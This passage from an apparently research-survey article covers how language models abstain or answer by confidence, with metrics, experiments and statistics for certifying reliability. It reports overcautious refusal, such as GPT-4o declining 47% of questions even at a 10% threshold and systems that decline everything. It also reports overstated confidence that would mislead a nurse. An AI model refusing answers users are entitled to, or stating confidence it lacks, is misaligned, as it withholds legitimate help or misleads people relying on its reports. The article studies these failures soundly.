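where *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, *G* is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, as a share of the questions answered, and *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The accurate system at 40% coverage withholds 600 answers, of which 240 are wrong, so *D* is 0.4. With *G* at zero, the formula gives 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.05, the 5% in the first table. The cautious system can't separate its two best groups and has to pick 400 answers from them at random. Its *D* is 0.357, and its error rate is 11.4%.

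Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a training method from Wei and colleagues that rewards right answers and neither rewards nor penalizes abstentions. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for withholding the original model's least probable answers, and 84.6% for withholding the answers that varied most in meaning when the model tried again. TruthRL was still more accurate at the same coverage because, for every 100 answers given, training had corrected about five more than it had made wrong. Someone comparing only hallucination rates would have attributed all of the improvement to better abstention.

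The researchers then trained models for correctness alone and used a small classifier on the model's internal state to filter out answers. The average error rate was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at the same coverage, but it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The results are close to a tie, though the classifier's threshold for withholding answers can still be adjusted.

An evaluator can also set a maximum error rate and measure coverage, the share of questions a system can answer within that limit. This is closer to what a hospital would ask. If at most 5% of answers may be wrong, the accurate system can answer 40% of the questions and the cautious one none. This measure can exaggerate small differences in error rate. At a limit of 10%, the accurate system can answer 60% of the questions (its safest group and two thirds of the next), while the cautious one still can't answer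 any, because its best error rate is 11.4%. At a limit of 11.5%, the cautious system can answer about 70%.

### The area under the curve

Researchers who don't want to pick a coverage or an error limit often report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate averaged over every level of coverage. A lower AURC is better. The accurate system has an AURC of 0.102 and the cautious one 0.139, while a system that ranks its answers at random has an AURC equal to its overall error rate, here 0.26.

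The average weights errors near the top of the ranking much more heavily than errors near the bottom. An answer a fraction *x* of the way down the ranking counts at every coverage above *x*, and at coverage *k* its share of the answers is proportional to 1/*k*. Integrating over coverage gives an error at position *x* a weight of −ln *x*, which is 4.6 at the 1% mark, 0.69 at the midpoint and 0.11 at the 90% mark.

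Jeremias Traub and colleagues argued in 2024 that this weighting is excessive. They proposed averaging the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, instead of the error rate among the answers it gives. An error at position *x* then has a weight of 1 − *x*, so an error near the top counts about twice as much as one in the middle, rather than almost seven times as much. The accurate system scores 0.067 on their measure and the cautious one 0.079. For two systems of equal accuracy, this measure always gives the same ranking as AUROC.

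Whether the heavier weighting is a fault depends on the use. The nurse relies only on the most confident answers, so a score that weights errors there more heavily suits her. But AURC sets the weight by an answer's rank, regardless of the confidence the system stated. It penalizes an error in a system's top-ranked answer equally whether the system stated 40% or 99% confidence, though only the 99% claim would have misled her.

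For the same reason, understatement that keeps the answers in the same order does not change any measure of ranking. The next table adds a system that has the same knowledge as the accurate system but halves every confidence, stating 0.475, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1. The figures assume that tied answers are ordered randomly.

| System | Error rate at 40% coverage | Coverage at 5% error | AURC | Average overconfidence | Utility |
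|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 40% | 0.102 | 0 | 0.341 |
| Accurate, then halved | 5% | 40% | 0.102 | 0 | 0.267 |
| Cautious | 11.4% | 0% | 0.139 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Boastful | 26% | 0% | 0.260 | 0.022 | 0.290 |

The halved system gets full marks on the first three measures, but a user who took its numbers at face value and asked for 90% reliability would get no answers.

The last two columns show average overconfidence and utility, the two measures He and colleagues used to compare RLEC and RLCR. Both depend on the numbers a system states. Average overconfidence is how far accuracy falls below the target, and utility is the score, each averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9.

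Average overconfidence and utility each make up for a weakness in the other. Average overconfidence is zero for the accurate, halved and cautious systems. It would also be zero for a system that never answered, but that system's utility would be zero too. Average overconfidence separates the cautious system from the boastful one, while utility hardly does, because over ten evenly spaced targets the cautious system loses about as much by withholding answers as the boastful one loses by guessing.

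Averaging over the targets still obscures how well a system serves the users who need the most reliability. At a target of 0.9, a right answer earns only 0.1, and the accurate system's whole gain at that target adds 0.002 to its utility of 0.341. A system could be useless to everyone who needs 90% reliability and still have almost the same average, so evaluators should also publish the results at each target.

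### Figures that belong together

For a model that only answers or abstains, the most useful pair of figures is the percentages of questions it gets right and wrong. Together they show both the errors of a model that guesses and the lack of right answers from a model that always abstains. Readers can also choose their own penalty, *L*, for a wrong answer and subtract *L* times the percentage wrong from the percentage right. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the same net score as its predecessor, Fable 5, with higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right and 23.8% wrong, while Fable 5 got 65.4% right and 22.0% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gave one extra wrong answer for each extra right one, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good should prefer Fable 5.

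For a model that states its confidence, a benchmark needs to report two numbers at each confidence target a user might set: the share of questions on which the model's confidence reaches the target, and the share of those answers that are wrong. At a target of 0.9, the accurate system would reach the target on 40% of questions and get 5% of those wrong. The boastful system would reach it on every question and get 26% wrong. The cautious system would never reach it, so its error rate would be undefined.

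That last result could come from ignorance or from reluctance to answer, and neither pair shows which. To find out, the evaluator has to make the model answer every question and report its accuracy, as He and colleagues did. If MiniCPM5-1B got 3% right when forced to answer, its refusals would be good judgment, whereas the cautious system would get 74%.

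## Whether models answer or abstain according to their own confidence

A refusal shows good judgment only if the model declined because it estimated that its answer would probably be wrong. All four views likewise require some estimate of the system's chance of being right, and require the system or someone else to act on that estimate.

Moon divides the requirement into three parts that can fail separately: the model has to know that it may abstain, compare its estimated chance of being right with the threshold, and have a usable estimate to compare. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model knows it may abstain.

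### One added line

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the 1,000 short questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which asks about both obscure and famous subjects. Each prompt stated a threshold *t*, described as the credit the model would get for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, every checkpoint scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

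On 500 of the questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". Average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 0.5 to 0.9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

| Model | No added line, *t* = 0.5 | No added line, *t* = 0.9 | "I abstain" line, *t* = 0.5 | "I abstain" line, *t* = 0.9 |
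|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

Moon also asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was true and converted the responses into calibrated probabilities. By that measure, the average checkpoint should have increased its abstention rate from 54% at a threshold of 0.5 to 96% at 0.9. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room to decline more questions, unlike a model that already declines 93%, but their abstention rates changed by only about three percentage points.

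The added line both names the refusal and requires a short reply. The short reply is probably not the cause, since asking for a few words lowered abstention at the 0.75 threshold to 9%. A sentence inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised abstention to 55%. Two paraphrases of the same 0.75 rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, so the wording mattered far more than the number.

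### Declined at 0.5, answered at 0.9

If a model's confidence estimate is fixed and it declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, it shouldn't answer that question at 0.9. Moon searched for such reversals across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average, 13.5% of questions had at least one reversal, and the share ranged from 1.4% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

Some of these reversals may be noise. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them. Many of its decisions must therefore be close enough that a small change in the prompt can reverse them. The number of reversals also depends on the definition of abstention, because the grader counted many replies that never openly declined to answer. When only open refusals are counted, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints reversed their decisions on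 32% to 54% of questions, and the other nine did so on 2.3% or fewer. The check is therefore strong evidence against OLMo 3 but much weaker evidence about the others.

A model can pass the check by declining everything, so passing proves little. With the "I abstain" line, reversals across three thresholds fell to 2%, largely because the models declined almost everything.

The checkpoints answered few questions, but they were right on more than 80% of those, compared with 47% when they had to answer every question. When Moon instead picked the same number of questions using the models' own judgment of whether their answers were true, accuracy did not clearly improve. The models were choosing which questions to answer based on something close to confidence, but the threshold had almost no effect on how many they answered.

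### Giving the model its probability

Moon tested whether the models could apply the rule at all by supplying the probability. On 50 questions, the prompt showed a checkpoint its own answer and a stated chance, from 20% to 95%, that the answer was correct.

If the stated chance is 80%, a model following the rule should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9, so its probability of answering should fall from 1 to 0 between the two. At 20%, 40% or 95%, the right decision is the same at both thresholds, so the probability shouldn't change. Moon's score is the average fall where the decision should change minus the average fall where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that switches gradually in the right places would also score well below 1, but it would still reach 0.22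 if the switch were moderately gradual.

The same comparison with no question or answer in the prompt gave an average of 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. When the prompt included a real answer, those checkpoints scored about 0.05 or less. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because Tulu 3 weighted its own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated number. That explanation doesn't apply to OLMo 3, which relied almost entirely on the stated number and still scored below 0.1.

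Two larger models did better on 20 questions, with 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4. They could apply a threshold to a probability they were given, but the threshold hardly affected their decisions about their own answers.

The models' judgments of whether an answer was true were usable, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.83. Confidence expressed in words was much less useful, because eight of the 12 checkpoints gave a confidence of 90% or more for at least 93% of their answers.

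### Turning confidence up and down

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. They then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

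GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round predicted which ones. That confidence had about ten times the effect of any alternative factor, such as the difficulty of the question or how easily a search could find relevant text. The prompt gave no confidence threshold, but GPT-4o behaved as if it were using one of about 77%, DeepSeek one of about 74%, and Gemma 3 27B one of about 38%.

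To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred answering only weakly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the average activity of the weak group from that of the strong group to get a direction representing greater confidence. They then added or subtracted a small amount of it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

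Gemma declined about 28% of the questions when left unchanged, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answer options, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned its confidence into a decision.

That breakdown hardly explains why Gemma abstained less. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. A shift of probability away from abstaining is therefore nearly the same thing as abstaining less. The steering direction has a related weakness. The researchers built it from the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so it may reflect a simple inclination to answer as well as a belief about being right. The prediction from the first round, when there was no option to abstain,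 is better evidence that belief matters, but it is only a correlation.

Acting on confidence also helped these models only to a limited extent. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer all of them, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. If its answer choices were the same in both cases, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. For Gemma, going from the strongest downward push to the strongest upward push raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, and about half of the extra answers were right.

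A model's confidence may not be a single quantity. The researchers also asked each model to rate its chosen answer in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, and the two were only loosely related. Yet in all four models, each helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the other. Training a model to state an accurate number may therefore leave some causes of its abstention unchanged.

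### Thresholds that larger models partly follow

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers told each model to rate its chance of being right without writing it down, and to abstain if that chance was below a stated threshold. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed the rule consistently. The researchers estimate from a fitted curve that when GPT-4o has 80% confidence in an answer, it abstains about 53% of the time at a threshold of 50%, where the rule says it should never abstain, and about 80% of the time at a threshold of 90%, where it should always abstain.

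Moon points out that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should have declined none. The prompt may have encouraged declining by describing the fifth option as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds better than a refusal.

With the first version of the prompt, Gemma declined under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. This is a fair way to test whether Gemma can follow a threshold, but it provides little evidence about whether Gemma will follow one written by a user.

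### Payoffs in the prompt

RiskEval, which Jiawei Wang and colleagues published in 2026, varies the stated penalty for a wrong answer and checks whether a model's decisions to answer or abstain agree with the confidence it expresses in words. Moon reports that models abstained at nearly the same rate as the penalty changed. Applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards earned higher scores than letting the model decide whether to answer.

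In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's decisions about when to answer by changing only the prompt. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence, told it the points for each outcome, and added five principles about honesty, humility and evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p*, the chance of being right, is above 0.7 (2*p* − 1 > 0.4). After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

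They compared this with simply withholding the answers in which the model stated the least confidence, at the same coverage.

| Model (PopQA) | Coverage | Errors among answers, I-CALM | Errors among answers, filter on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved the quality of abstention by 28.7% on average. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers kept, minus one. Most of the average gain comes from Llama, which improved by 78%, while GPT-5 mini got 8% worse. On the stronger models, the prompt and the filter perform almost equally well.

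Under the announced payoffs, all three models did worse with the full prompt than if they had always abstained, which would have earned 40 points per hundred questions. GPT-5 mini's results were worth about 34 points, Gemini's 37 and Llama's 21. When the prompt only told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, its results were worth about 45. That instruction made it answer only 29% of the questions, which happened to suit these payoffs.

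The size of the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect. Without the five principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 48.1% of its wrong answers when the penalty was 1 point and 47.4% when it was 100. The reward for abstaining had a larger effect, but the model still answered when it should have abstained. When an abstention earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, abstaining always scored higher, yet the model still gave 67.7% of its right answers.

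When the researchers removed the request for a confidence estimate, coverage fell from 56% to 25% and the measure of abstention quality fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Having to give a number seems to stop the model from refusing indiscriminately, though it doesn't make the model follow the payoffs.

### Size, wording and training

Whether confidence affects abstention and whether models obey a stated threshold are separate questions, and treating them separately removes much of the disagreement. The steering experiment and Moon's well-chosen answers both suggest that models decline questions they are less sure of. But stating a threshold changes how confident they must be to answer by a fair amount in some cases and not at all in others.

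Model size explains part of the range. In three model families, the larger version responded more to a supplied probability, and the models that clearly shifted with an instructed threshold were mostly large. The four frontier models in the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues also abstained more as the threshold rose, though still too little at strict thresholds. But in Moon's eight additional models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold changed abstention by less than five points with the "I abstain" line. Gemma, at 27 billion, responded strongly once the researchers found the right paraphrase, so the wording must also explain much of the range.

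The prompts under which models were more responsive tell the model to choose an answer, judge its probability and compare that with the threshold. They also list abstaining as one of the numbered options. Moon's prompt only states the scoring rule and leaves the model to work out how to apply it. An earlier study that Moon cites found that frontier models chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs.

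Training can make even small models respond to a confidence threshold, as He and colleagues showed with a four-billion-parameter model. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't been trained on and where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. The share of questions answered fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and reversals almost vanished.

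However, the model's learned behavior depended on how the prompt was worded. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at the 0.75 threshold rose from about 6% to 93%. When the prompt stated the rule as points lost for an error, coverage stayed near 40% whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 4. A user who phrases the request differently from the training data could get a system that appears to follow a strict threshold but answers nearly everything.

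### Moving the threshold outside the model

Software can apply the threshold instead, as it did with Terven and colleagues' selector. A stricter threshold then cannot increase coverage, whatever the prompt's wording.

Moon applied this to the 12 checkpoints, using their calibrated judgments of their own answers. The last two columns give the points gained per hundred questions compared with always abstaining, where a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns *t*.

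| *t* | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy, "I abstain" line | Accuracy, outside threshold | Gain, "I abstain" line | Gain, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.5 | 0.1 |

At 0.5, the outside threshold was clearly better for every checkpoint because it allowed hundreds of answers that were worth giving. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. At 0.9, it gained 0.1 points, compared with the 4.7 points a perfect selector would have gained. A strict threshold is useful only when there are fine distinctions in confidence near certainty, and software that enforces the threshold can't add them.

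The method also needs marked answers for calibration. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the system scored lower than it would have by always abstaining when calibrated on 100 marked answers, but higher when calibrated on 200. Moon took the table's calibration data from the test questions themselves, and a threshold set on one kind of question can fail on another.

In October 2026, two teams compared outside selection with models trained to abstain. Terven and colleagues compared their selector with the original model's calibrated filter on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, with an error rate of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. Since they answered almost equally often, the selector's lower error rate means it was better at recognising right answers.

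The models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the selector. On average over two thresholds, the best of them answered 27.6% of questions and got 22.1% of those answers wrong, while the selector answered 30.9% and got 14.5% wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions the best trained model answered by only 2.0 percentage points, while the selector's share fell from about 41% to 21%.

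The reward helps explain the model's weak response to the threshold *t*. An answer earned 1 − *t* if right and −*t* if wrong, so when no response in a group abstains, raising *t* lowers every reward equally and does not change the comparison within the group. The model learns about the threshold only from groups in which some responses abstain. Each reinforcement-learning run also took about two hours, compared with less than 40 minutes for a selector, although the selector adds a checking step to every answer.

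In the other comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that an outside filter and TruthRL performed almost equally well at matched coverage, but only the filter can be adjusted after training. The main opposing evidence comes from Mohamadi and colleagues, whose separately trained models outperformed a threshold on stated confidence when the penalty was high. If a developer knows that every user needs the same strict standard, training for it may still be the best option.

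### What each view can rely on

Most of these results are compatible with the view that only confident claims need to be reliable, provided that something outside the model enforces the confidence threshold or the model is trained to follow it. Stating the threshold in a prompt is not enough. With the "I abstain" line and a stated threshold of 0.9, Moon's checkpoints were right on 81% of their answers, so a nurse who had been promised 90% would have been misled.

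The view that models should be calibrated at every confidence level holds up best here, because it doesn't require the model to act on its confidence. It requires a number that a person or a program can use, and a separate check can supply that number if the model's own statements of confidence are useless. A model that refuses to answer before anyone sees a number is still a problem for this view. GPT-4o's implied threshold of 77%, for example, would deny many answers to a user who would accept 60% confidence.

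Giving confident errors more weight in the score has the same advantage, and the results at 0.9 strengthen the case for it. If strict thresholds fail because high confidence estimates are too coarse, a score that emphasises those estimates addresses the right problem. None of these experiments tested whether such a score fixes it.

The proposal to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question is weakest in its simplest form, which relies on a sentence in the prompt alone. It can still work if the system reads the penalty from the request and uses it to set a confidence threshold outside the model. The other option is to train the model to take the penalty into account, but the trained model would first have to pass tests with wordings it had never seen.

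An extended version of Moon's method would show clearly whether current frontier models answer or abstain according to their own confidence. An evaluator would first make the model answer every question in a set of mixed difficulty and give a confidence for each answer. These confidences, calibrated on a separate set of questions, would determine the share of questions the model should decline at any threshold. The evaluator would then state thresholds from 0.1 to 0.99 in several wordings, including points lost for errors, credit for abstaining and a plain request for 90% reliability, and repeat each prompt often enough to tell reversals from noise.

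A model that follows its own confidence would decline roughly the expected share of questions in every wording, and at equal coverage its answers would be about as accurate as those an outside threshold selects. If a model doesn't do this, the supplied-probability test would help show why. If it fails even with the probability in the prompt, it can't or won't apply the rule. If it succeeds there but fails on its own answers, that would point to its confidence estimate or how it uses that estimate. Two scoring schemes provide an easy first check. The model should never abstain when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstentions earn no points, and it should always abstain when an abstention earns more points than a right answer.

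## How to check a claim of high reliability, and whether it holds on new questions

Someone has to show that answers above the confidence threshold are as reliable as the system claims, whether a model or outside software applies the threshold. This is hardest when the system claims near certainty, because checking the claim means counting errors, and errors are rare at that level.

### Three hundred answers without a mistake

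If a system's true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* claims in a row are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of a system's confident claims are wrong. The test has to be long enough that a system with a 1% error rate has at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a mistake, so 0.99ⁿ must be 0.05 or less. The test therefore needs at least 299 claims, and the system has to get them all right. The rule of three approximates this number by dividing 3 by the error rate, which gives 300.

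| Error rate to rule out | Claims needed, all correct | Questions needed if 2% draw such a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

Running 149,750 questions through a model takes little work, and a person has to mark only the 2,995 confident answers, but at five minutes each that would take a pharmacist about 250 hours. The answers also have to be fairly independent, since 300 questions about the same ten drugs are a much weaker test than 300 questions about different drugs.

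A single mistake raises the number of claims needed for the 1% test from 299 to 473. Good systems often fail the 299-claim version. A system that averages one mistake per 200 claims passes it only 22% of the time, and one that averages one per 1,000 still fails about a quarter of the time.

Exposing a badly wrong claim takes far less work. The nurse's system gives 99.9% confidence to answers that are right 95% of the time, so 59 of those answers have a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the 99.9% were accurate, the chance would be about 6%.

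When confidence is in the middle of the scale, even a small sample contains many errors. Marking 299 answers given with 60% confidence measures their accuracy to within about 5.6 percentage points, which is enough for most decisions that depend on a 60% claim. Near certainty, the same margin would not distinguish a perfect system from one that is wrong once in 18 answers. Estimating an error rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 145 answers when the rate is 40%, about 9,500 when it is 1% and about 96,000 when it is 0.1%.

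Developers have a practical reason to measure the middle range even if they care only about the highest confidence levels. If a system's 90% claims are right 80% of the time, marking a hundred of those answers will usually reveal it, and nobody should then trust its 99% claims without further evidence. Good calibration at 70%, 80% and 90% makes good calibration at 99.9% more plausible but doesn't establish it, because extending the curve that far assumes what the test is supposed to check.

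### When the answer key is wrong

These figures assume that the answer key is correct. If 1% of its entries are wrong, a perfect system has a 95% chance of being marked wrong at least once in 299 claims and therefore failing the test.

Errors in the answer key can also hide real mistakes. If a model learned an outdated dose from a textbook and the evaluator took the key from the same textbook, the test marks the model's wrong answer as right. If the key is wrong on a share η of the answers tested and the measured error rate is *m*, the true rate can lie anywhere from |*m* − η| to *m* + η. When the key is wrong on 1% of answers, a measured rate of 40% means a true rate between 39% and 41%, but a measured rate of 1% means a true rate between 0% and 2%. In the second case, the test can't distinguish a system that makes no errors from one with twice the measured error rate.

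Rechecking every apparent error by hand takes little work and catches correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses questions where the system and the answer key make the same mistake. To find those, someone has to recheck a sample of the answers marked right, ideally against a source that neither the system nor the key relied on.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested how random marking errors affect a confidence threshold. They used marked science questions from ARC-Challenge to set a threshold for Qwen3-4B that would keep errors among its answers below 10%, then flipped some of the marks. The share of questions the model answered fell from 84.9% to 83.0% with 1% of the marks flipped, to 56.6% with 5%, and to 8.5% with 10%. The error rate also fell, and the researchers consider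 this a safe way to fail.

Random flips are safe because most of them turn right answers into apparent errors, which makes the threshold stricter. But when the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the key marks it correct, and this loosens the threshold. The experiment also allowed a generous 10% error rate. With a 1% limit, flipping 1% of the marks would use up nearly the whole allowance even if the model made no mistakes.

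### From marked answers to a threshold

A developer often wants to test several thresholds and find the lowest one that keeps errors within a limit, so that the system answers as many questions as it safely can.

Choosing the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within a limit on one sample of marked answers is unreliable, because a threshold that only just meets the limit on that sample is as likely as not to miss it on the next. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models sort 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. They fitted a threshold for each language that kept errors within 5% on half of the requests. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 5% about half of the time.

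Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a safety margin. The developer collects *n* questions like those the system will face, records the system's answer and confidence for each, and marks the answers. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the wrong answers with confidence above it. If there are *k*, the developer adds one more, as though the next question were certain to produce such an error, and calculates (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The system then uses the lowest threshold that keeps this figure within the limit.

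The extra error is enough if the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the new question was equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1. The new question's expected chance of producing a wrong answer is then no more than the average over all of them. This guarantee holds however the model works and whether or not its confidence is calibrated, but a model with useless confidence values will answer very few questions.

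Take the thousand-question example as the marked data, and suppose the counts come out as expected.

| Threshold | Answers above it | Wrong | (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) | Upper limit on error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 20 | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 80 | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 180 | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 260 | 26.1% | 28.4% |

With a limit of 10%, the rule sets the threshold at 0.8. Of the 700 answers above it, 80 are wrong, or 11.4%. This is still within the limit, because the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A user who sees only the 700 answers would probably take "at most 10% errors" to mean that at most 10% of those answers are wrong.

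*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the original method applies to losses that can only fall as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted answers can rise or fall, since a stricter threshold may remove mostly right answers. Controlling it requires a different method, such as using the upper limits in the last column. Each is the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no more mistakes than were observed. With no mistakes, this is the same calculation that gave 299. For a maximum error rate of 10%, this rule picks the threshold of 0.95. With only 100 marked questions and the same proportions, the top group would contain 40 answers and two errors. Its upper limit would be 14.9%, so the system would have to decline everything.

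Testing many thresholds also means that one may pass by luck. To guarantee with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, a threshold tested alone needs 45 answers without a mistake. Correcting for 50 candidates raises that to 122. Yao and colleagues also tried starting from the strictest threshold and moving down until one failed, which needs no such correction. With 300 marked requests per language, this method certified a threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's, and only 11% for OpenAI's.

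### What an average promise leaves out

A certified threshold of this kind limits only the average error rate across questions. Suppose that 300 of the 400 answers above the 0.95 threshold concern adult doses and 100 concern children's, and that 5 of the adult answers and 15 of the children's are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, which is within a 10% limit, but the rate for children's doses is 15%. If the hospital then uses the system only on its children's ward, the overall rate rises to 15%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

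Researchers knew of this problem in image and text classifiers before language models were widely used. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets on which models tend to learn shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat that condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

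Letting the models abstain raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the worst-served group less than the others. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of the questions the models were most confident about raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the more confident answers within that group were more often wrong. Abstaining helped every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the models to be about equally accurate on all of them, but this requires knowing the groups during training.

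Salem and colleagues tried to extend the guarantee to each group. They arranged the questions in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top and easy, medium and hard ones below, and gave each group its own threshold. They divided the total 5% allowance for a mistaken guarantee among the groups so that all the limits hold at once. The method first checks each question against its own group's threshold. A question that fails can still pass a broader threshold, which the researchers set using only the questions that the narrower groups had left unanswered.

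They compared this with a single threshold on ARC-Challenge, using 500 random splits into calibration and test halves and a 10% limit on the share of answers that were wrong.

| Model | Answered, single threshold | Answered, by group | Error, single threshold | Error, by group | Splits over 10%, single threshold | Splits over 10%, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
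| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold was supposed to exceed the limit in at most 5% of splits, but it did so more often. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the bound they used is valid for small samples. A more likely cause is that they chose the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number they had tried. Chance variation in the test halves would also increase the number of splits over the limit.

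The case for separate thresholds looks stronger when the mix of questions changes. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Separate thresholds for each level reduced this to zero for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma. The levels were based on the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. But when they were based on another model's confidence, the error rate with a single threshold still exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials.

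Most of the group method's protection came from answering far fewer questions. Salem and colleagues also tested a single threshold strict enough that the models answered equally few, and it protected the worst-served group about as well. For Qwen, that group's error rate exceeded 10% in 1% of trials under either method. Under the ordinary single threshold, it exceeded 10% in at least 70% of trials for every model. The group method does provide a way to find out how many fewer questions to answer, which nobody could know without marked answers from each group. It is also of little use for a weak model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Qwen and Gemma got more than half of the questions wrong and ended up declining them all.

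Guarantees for several groups need much larger samples. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.1% in all of five patient groups at once, a hospital would need to check 4,603 claims from each group, or 23,015 in total, and find no errors.

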